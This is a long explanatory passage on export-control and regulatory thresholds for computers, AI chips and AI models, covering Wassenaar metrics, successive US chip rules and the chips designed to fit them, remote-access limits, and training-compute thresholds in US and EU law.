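more than twice the threshold. Even with the 34 teraflops that Nvidia lists without the matrix units, it rates about 82 WT. Yet the B300 server is the more powerful of the two for AI. At 16-bit arithmetic it reaches about 18,000 teraflops, against about 7,900 for the H100 server. The newer machine is more than twice as fast at the work that most buyers want it for, and its APP is about one-fiftieth as high.

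CTP would have ranked the two servers in the right order for AI, because it counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one. Officials had good reasons to drop it, and 64-bit speed is still a sensible measure for many scientific simulations. But APP is outdated for AI, and changing the threshold wouldn't help. A limit low enough to cover the B300 server would also cover many ordinary servers with two fast processors, and a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero however fast it is. The United States now controls AI chips with a separate rating, TPP, which includes operations shorter than 64 bits.

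### Overlooked numbers

A regulation may contain related thresholds in dozens of places, and officials have to find them all whenever they change one. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted to missing one for years. The bureau had to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain sales to military, police and intelligence buyers in countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism, but computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt. When national security controls began at 260 MTOPS, the exemption covered computers from 260 to 500. In 1998 the starting level rose to 2,000, so the exemption no longer covered any controlled computer and leaving it in place did no harm. The starting level rose several more times, but the 500 figure "was repeatedly overlooked" until the bureau deleted it in 2006.

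When the bureau switched to APP, it moved the CTP formula from the computer category to the electronics category, where some processor entries still used it. The reprinted text included a special calculation for machines of up to 194 MTOPS, apparently a remnant of the 195-MTOPS supercomputer limit that ended in 1994. The new rule also deleted a supplement on safeguards for fast computers but still referred exporters to it in another paragraph. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) followed more than a year later.

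Converting the smaller American thresholds caused other oddities. For each one, officials looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old level, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. In one paragraph 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT, while in another 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, so the lower threshold became the higher one. CTP and APP credit different operations, so there is no fixed conversion rate between them.

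The lowest level, where antiterrorism controls begin for countries such as Iran and Syria, went from 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, to 0.00001 WT. Almost any working computer exceeds it. The United States could have raised this threshold on its own, but presumably didn't because it wanted to require a license for nearly every computer sold to those countries. If so, the threshold still served its purpose even though it no longer described a fast computer.

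Other parts of the list had similar problems. Until 2016 it had an entry for underwater film cameras, although digital cameras in separate housings had replaced them. That year officials also removed certain seals made of fluorinated rubber, which drafters had listed by mistake. They had believed that the fluorine content made the seals resistant to heat and chemicals, but tests showed that it did not.

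The entries for machine tools, which cut metal parts, show that a control limit can depend on how accuracy is measured. In 2012 Wassenaar's members changed one accuracy limit from 6 microns to 4.5 because they had adopted a newer international standard for measuring it. Measured accuracy also depended partly on how far a machine compensated for its own errors, which officials thought might be a loophole. So in 2015 the members replaced accuracy with repeatability, a measure of how closely a machine returns to the same position each time, because compensation doesn't affect it.

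### Consensus and the Russian veto

Wassenaar's members can reach consensus quickly when none of them has much to lose. In May 2015 the United States relaxed its license rules for plasma dry etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into chips, because it had found that equivalent machines were available in China. That December, Wassenaar's members agreed to remove the machines from the list.

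A government can also loosen or tighten its own controls without consensus, and the United States loosened its computer controls this way in 2002. But when only one member controls an item, a buyer it turns down can try to buy from another member.

The pandemic disrupted the yearly meetings. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes that year's plenary as the first since 2019. When it opened on 30 November 2022, Russia had already invaded Ukraine, and many of the other members had sharply restricted exports to Russia. Wassenaar requires unanimity, as CoCom did, but Russia has been a member from the beginning, whereas the Soviet Union never belonged to CoCom. Russia can therefore veto controls on technology that other members most want to keep from it.

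In the September 2025 act that updated the EU's list, the European Commission (2025) blamed "the behaviour of Russia" for the difficulty of reaching agreement. The Commission is not a neutral source, and the public statements that Wassenaar's chairs issue after each plenary can't be used to check its claim, because they list what the members agreed but not which proposals failed or who objected. But a Russian veto would explain why governments that had long worked through Wassenaar began to coordinate new controls outside it.

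Russia has not blocked every change. In December 2024 the members added sub-orbital spacecraft and their components to the Munitions List, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also agreed to control technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing, and clarified several entries, including those for directed-energy weapons and certain materials used to make chips.

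The 2025 plenary, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December, mostly revised existing controls. Members updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Neither year's statement mentions new controls on quantum computers or AI chips.

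So the members could still correct the list and remove items from it, but they had much more trouble extending it to new technologies, which several of them considered urgent.

### Controls outside Wassenaar

In 2024 France, Britain and Canada introduced closely matching controls of their own, and the United States followed in September. The American rule covered quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and know-how for the newest transistor designs. It also created a license exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them.

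For quantum computers, the drafters combined two performance parameters, the number of qubits (the basic units that store and process quantum information) and the error rate of a standard operation on two qubits. They included the error rate because a large machine that makes many mistakes may be less useful than a smaller, more accurate one. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is controlled only if its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The limit loosens as the number of qubits grows, and machines with 2,000 or more qubits are controlled whatever their error rate. These thresholds will presumably need revision as the machines improve, but the governments that adopted them can agree on new ones without Russia.

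The European Union's common list runs to about 250 pages, and the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) describes it as implementing internationally agreed controls. EU countries can also keep national lists, but these create a particular difficulty for the EU because an exporter in one country may need a license for something that an exporter next door can ship freely. In January 2024 the Commission raised the need for uniform controls across all 27 countries.

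The solution was to treat a promise among EU governments as an international commitment. On 23 May 2025 they informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar itself had not adopted those controls. This allowed the Commission to update the common list, and it adopted the new version on 8 September, with what the University of Liège (2025) describes as measures against risks on which the international forums could not agree unanimously. The additional items have codes in a separate 500 series, such as 3B501 for chipmaking equipment. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* gives 15 November 2025 as the date the new version took effect, less than six months after the governments notified the Commission. Some EU countries had introduced such controls a year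 or more earlier.

Some EU countries still keep national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a compilation of them in July 2026. Finland's list covers GPUs and another type of AI chip, the Netherlands' covers chipmaking tools, and Spain's includes quantum computers. Any EU country may require a license for an item on another's list, so one government's addition can spread to other countries without a vote.

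The next update of the common EU list came a year after the first. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the update combined Wassenaar's 2025 decisions with further commitments among EU governments. It added some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns in chipmaking. The new version took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB.

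These arrangements let governments add controls despite a veto, but they don't let them change what is already on the Wassenaar list. Raising the 70 WT threshold or replacing APP with another metric would still require Russia's consent. A government that considered the threshold outdated could exempt computers from its own license requirement without changing the common text, much as the United States did in 2002. Wassenaar's next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

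## AI chip thresholds and the chips designed to fit them, 2022–2026

The United States limited sales of AI chips to China without waiting for Wassenaar. On 7 October 2022 it announced a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 3A090, for the fastest chips for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The bureau promised to switch to an international control if a multilateral forum adopted one.

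The old limits on computers went out of date mainly because ordinary products got faster. The limits on AI chips prompted a more deliberate response. Nvidia designed most of these chips, and whenever the entry changed, its engineers could design a chip to stay just below the new thresholds.

### Two conditions in October 2022

The new entry covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both arithmetic speed and data exchange with other chips. The arithmetic threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The data exchange threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), totaled in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

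Multiplying by bit length puts short and long numbers on one scale. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest product counts, so this measure includes the short-number arithmetic that APP leaves out. The exporter uses the best speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, excluding gains from "sparsity", which skips multiplications by zero and can double the advertised figure.

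Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second according to the company's specifications:

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The A100's links to other graphics processors carry 600 GB/s. Both thresholds are so close to the chip's figures that officials very likely based them on it.

The transfer rate was a reasonable measure because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Requiring both a high transfer rate and high processing speed also exempted gaming cards, which can be fast but lack such links between chips.

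An exporter needed a license to send a controlled chip to China, and officials would normally refuse it. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the bureau also claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chips whose production relied on American technology, software or tools.

In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 for the Chinese market with links of 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, again with 400 GB/s, against 900 for the H100. A chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server also counts, and it adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 for the H800:

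A800: 400 + 64 = 464 GB/s

H800: 400 + 128 = 528 GB/s

Both chips were below 600, so the entry didn't cover them regardless of their processing speed. The H800 scored about 15,800 on the processing measure, more than three times the threshold for that measure.

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by sending less data between chips. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes how the team limited the data sent between them.

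### Total Processing Performance and density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to the A800 and H800. It removed the transfer rate criterion, as the National Law Review explains, so a chip could fall under the entry for its arithmetic performance alone. The rule took effect in mid-November 2023.

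The rule also gave the processing measure a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The teraflops advertised on data sheets already include both operations, so in practice an exporter still multiplies that figure by the bit length.

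Performance density was new:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the processing dies that have modern three-dimensional transistors. The two numbers together determine which of three groups a data-center chip falls into.

| TPP | Outside the entry | Notification to the bureau | License |
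|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau said it wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 thresholds but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the density parameter was meant to prevent workarounds such as combining many small chips.

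Suppose a manufacturer divided an H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but also a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 19 and all four would need a license. The manufacturer would have to divide the H100 into ten to get each piece under 1,600, and the customer would then have to connect ten chips to replace one.

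The density limit partly addressed the problem of clusters, which had undermined the limits on computers. The list still rated each chip separately, but the new limit made it much less useful to split a fast chip into a few slower ones.

The density limits also make exportable chips expensive. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 2,400 / 3.2 = 750 square millimeters of silicon to stay outside the entry. That is close to the largest die that chipmaking machines can print in one piece, about 858 square millimeters. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than 3,000 square millimeters.

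The density limits apply only to chips that their makers design or market for data centers. Other chips fall under the entry only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. This brought intended use back into the list, but it did not exempt every consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so the company made a slightly slower version for China.

For chips in the notification group, the exporter sends the bureau the TPP, the density and a data sheet showing the chip's purpose and how the company markets it. Officials then have 25 days to demand a license. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified this procedure and corrected several mistakes in the 2023 rule. Ten entries referred to a note that the drafters had deleted before publication. A more serious error had accidentally loosened some controls, so that certain computers needed a license for fewer countries if they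 contained a restricted AI chip than if they didn't.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in early 2024. It uses the same die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, except those for the H20, which come from specifications published in the trade press.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit teraflops | 312 | 989.5 | 148 |
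| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Links to other GPUs (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | about 2,000 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

For the H100 and the H20, the calculations are:

H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 15,832 / 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368, and 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP was 1.3 percent below 2,400. A chip with that TPP needed neither a license nor a notification if its density was under 3.2, as the H20's was. Because the rules no longer limited transfer rates, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB/s links that it had removed from the H800.

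The H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training, with 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. Running a trained model depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. The 2022 rule had explicitly excluded connections to working memory from the transfer rate, and neither TPP nor density includes memory bandwidth.

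Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, and a single user. Reading all the weights once takes:

H100: 70 / 3,350 ≈ 0.021 seconds

H20: 70 / 4,000 ≈ 0.018 seconds

The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes less than a thousandth of a second on either chip. Both spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, so the H20, which reads memory faster, can generate about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

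The H20's advantage disappears as more people use the model at once. The chip can read the weights once and apply them to every user's next token, but each additional user adds arithmetic. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. The calculation leaves out the data the chip has to read for each conversation, and including it would favor the H20.

In late 2024, companies began to sell models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so running models took up more of the industry's computing. TPP remained a fair guide to how useful a chip was for training, but it was an outdated measure of how well the chip ran trained models.

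### Controls on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The threshold was a bandwidth of 2 GB/s per square millimeter of the stack, which all HBM then in production exceeded.

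This rule covered HBM sold on its own, but not HBM already inside a processor. Chinese chip designers could no longer freely buy the stacks, though a Chinese internet company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM. The rule made sense as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers, a main aim of the December package, but it didn't limit what Chinese companies could run on American chips.

The government closed that gap by letter. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials had told the company that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement used the H20 itself as the threshold and added no new number to the published list. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it wrote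 off $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

Three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that the administration had changed its mind and promised to grant licenses. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted China to keep using American technology. The H20's memory speed had not changed since April. By August, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

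### A higher limit for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, and AMD its rival MI325X, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a license, but if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it.

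AMD lists 1,307.4 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the MI325X:

TPP: 1,307.4 × 16 ≈ 20,918, or 99.6 percent of the limit

Memory bandwidth: 6,000 / 6,500 ≈ 92 percent of the limit

The MI325X would have exceeded the limit if it had been half a percent faster. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, each about three-quarters of the limit. Officials evidently chose the two products before setting the limits just above the faster one. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

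Memory bandwidth now had a published limit, with a definition that leaves chip designers little room to design around it. The definition counts all data traffic between the processor and its memory, whether the memory is inside or outside the package, except traffic that the exporter has already included in the figure for connections to other chips.

Other conditions make it hard to design a chip to fit this rule. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. A company's shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, so a chip that nobody buys in the United States can't be shipped to China at all. An independent American laboratory now has to test samples from every shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the manufacturer's brochure.

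Applicants must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. They must name any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and describe how the buyer will keep out military and intelligence users.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The H200 had not changed since it went on sale in 2024, but Nvidia now sold something much faster. That is a good reason to relax the limit if the aim is to keep China a generation behind, but a poor one if the aim is to prevent particular uses, such as the weapons design and surveillance that the bureau named in 2022, because an H200 is as useful for those as it ever was.

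Sales were slow to start. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reported that he had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, so Beijing was probably more responsible for the delay. In August China let in a limited number for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

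Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping the chips. The January rule was still in force, although the main company it was written for had stopped using it.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

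A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on a server in Malaysia and controlling it over the internet. A limit on shipments to China doesn't prevent this, because the chip never enters the country. The unit of control was outdated because the list rated the hardware that crossed the border, even though the customer wanted computing rather than the hardware itself.

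American officials had already tried to control more than single chips. The October 2022 rule required a license for certain goods if the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. The rule did not cover supercomputers that Chinese companies rented outside China.

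The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to supply 3A090 chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Existing data centers that provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license.

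Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips that such companies can use. In numbers of chips, that is:

A100: 12,000,000 / 4,992 ≈ 2,404

H100 or H200: 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

B200: 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 come to about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit.

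If several data centers share work over a network as a single system, the exporter has to count them together. This addresses the most obvious way to split up a large order. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected centers, but it would have trouble training one large model on them.

Whether rented chips need a license can depend on what the customer runs on them, as well as on the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show a user, on the ground that they don't pose the same danger. Someone therefore has to find out what the customer is running.

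The same rule requires licenses for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless an American company owns the buyer. Officials saw a higher risk of diversion in these countries. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that included a control on AI model weights. The government had never enforced the scheme.

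Congress had been moving in the same direction. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for AI chips or have the Commerce Department track the chips.

### What prompted each change

Several of these revisions responded to a chip or practice the previous rule had not covered. Others reflected a new decision about what China should be allowed to buy.

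| Date | Change | Main cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License at 4,800, if the transfer rate is at least 600 GB/s | Policy | 4,800 in force; transfer rate dropped |
| October 2023 | TPP and density limits, no transfer rate | A800 and H800 | In force |
| December 2024 | Limit on separate HBM | Policy, and the growing importance of memory | In force |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 | The H20's memory bandwidth | Government agreed to grant licenses from August 2025 |
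| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below TPP 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | Policy | In force |
| November 2026 | License above 12,000,000 TPP of remote access | Renting abroad | In force |

Officials have not raised the 4,800 threshold in four years, whereas they raised the computer limits repeatedly around 2000. The January 2026 rule came closest, with a figure of 21,000, which is 4.4 times as high, but it changed only how officials review license applications.

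Meanwhile, ordinary products have passed the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, rates about 6,700, well above the data-center chip on which the threshold seems to have been based. Officials may still leave the number unchanged. The 2022 rule that created 3A090 also reprinted an older entry for microprocessors with a clock rate above 25 megahertz, a speed typical of the late 1980s. That entry matters only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

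In one case officials allowed for ordinary progress by scheduling increases in a limit. A chip factory can't always tell how fast a customer's design will be, so a January 2025 rule required factories to presume that advanced processors fall under 3A090. One way to rebut the presumption was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways designers from some countries can rebut the presumption.

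### Did the controls work?

The best evidence that they did is how much less computing power China has than the United States. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle was chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

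If the chip limits had been ineffective, Chinese companies would presumably have filled such sites with Nvidia's best products. On this view, the constant revision doesn't show that the limits failed, because each redesigned chip was less capable than the one it replaced, at least for training. The H800 had slower links than the H100, and the H20 had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) also noted that the press expected updates at least once a year.

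The 7 percent figure compares two sites rather than two countries, though, and leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. It also can't separate the effect of the chip thresholds from that of the limits on chipmaking equipment, which probably do more than the thresholds to limit Huawei's chip production.

Considerable evidence suggests that the thresholds mostly changed how Chinese companies got Nvidia's chips. Every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An export lawyer told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's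 *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be on the order of a million chips. The estimate comes from a summary of the firm's work and is hard to check, but even half that amount would be a large leak.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue over the next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion a quarter, a rate of less than $10 billion a year. Not all of the forecast loss is Chinese demand, since some customers in Southeast Asia may switch suppliers to avoid the paperwork. But if the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese companies were using far more American computing through third countries than they were importing under license.

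It is harder to judge whether the controls also pushed China toward its own chips. When the United States finally offered the H200, Beijing refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. James reported that Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market by August 2026. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long warned against conceding that market.

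But the American controls can't be the only cause. The bureau wrote in December 2024 that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. The controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept slower domestic chips they might otherwise have avoided, and probably sped up a policy Beijing would have pursued anyway.

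## Training-compute thresholds for AI models, 2023–2026

Chip limits control the equipment used to train AI models. Since 2023, several governments have also set thresholds for the models themselves, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the laws express the thresholds as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

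### Estimating training compute

The estimate depends on the number of a model's weights, also called parameters, and the number of tokens in its training text. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, explains the arithmetic for a simple layer. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Training then works backward through the layer to find out how to change each weight, which takes four more. For N parameters and D tokens,

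training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the American one of 10²⁶. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

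An outsider who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, which is typical for training, about 32,500 Nvidia H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A cloud company can check such an estimate against its own records without seeing the model.

Laws and experts disagree about which operations to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then improve it with further training on selected examples or by rewarding good answers. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts this later training, along with the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training. They found that later training usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent for the large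 models they knew of. If later training counted, the many other companies that adapt a finished model would each have to recalculate the total.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
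| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission |
| US export rule (January 2025, never enforced) | 10²⁶, or higher as open models improve | License to send unpublished weights abroad | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Public safety information and incident reports | State legislature |
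| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports | State legislature |

None of these laws bans a model for exceeding its threshold. Under the executive order, a developer had to tell the government what it was training and how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming (tests that try to make a model do harm). The order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order fifteen months after it was issued.

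The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users, and can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

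California sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish basic safety information and report serious incidents. Only those developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027 a state agency has to review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

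### A control on model weights

The January 2025 export rule was the first American attempt to put the weights of AI models on the Commerce Control List. A company can train an AI system to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove that protection more easily. Weights are also easy to copy, so one theft could spread them around the world. BIS therefore created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of any model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train.

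The bureau chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations partly because models below it were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers. Officials also expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities much easier. They called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

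Officials would normally refuse a license. The main exception was for companies based in the United States or one of 18 close partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, if they took specified security measures. The rule did not add restrictions on using a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Two exemptions concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Published weights needed no license, however much compute the model was trained with. The bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

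The second exemption was for closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. According to the rule's introduction, a closed model would need no license if it was less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal it. The entry itself put this in terms of operations. Let C be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model needed a license only if its training compute was at least 10²⁶ and at least C:

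threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and C.

In January 2025 C was below 10²⁶, so it did not affect the threshold. If a company then published a model so capable that others would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match it, the threshold would immediately rise to 3 × 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a license. No official would have to propose the change, and no other government would have to agree. The threshold would follow models already released, whereas the computer limits of 1999 to 2002 had followed forecasts of what manufacturers would soon sell.

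Under the entry, C could only rise. When researchers publish a more efficient training method, matching the best open model takes fewer operations, which would ordinarily lower C. The entry ruled out such decreases "to provide certainty". Otherwise, weights that a company had exported without a license in March could require one in June because other researchers had published a more efficient method.

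The arrangement kept the threshold from becoming outdated, but it meant that a Chinese company, for example, could loosen an American export control by publishing a sufficiently good model. That is defensible on grounds of foreign availability, because withholding something that anyone can download achieves little. But the threshold would keep rising even if the best open model was already dangerous.

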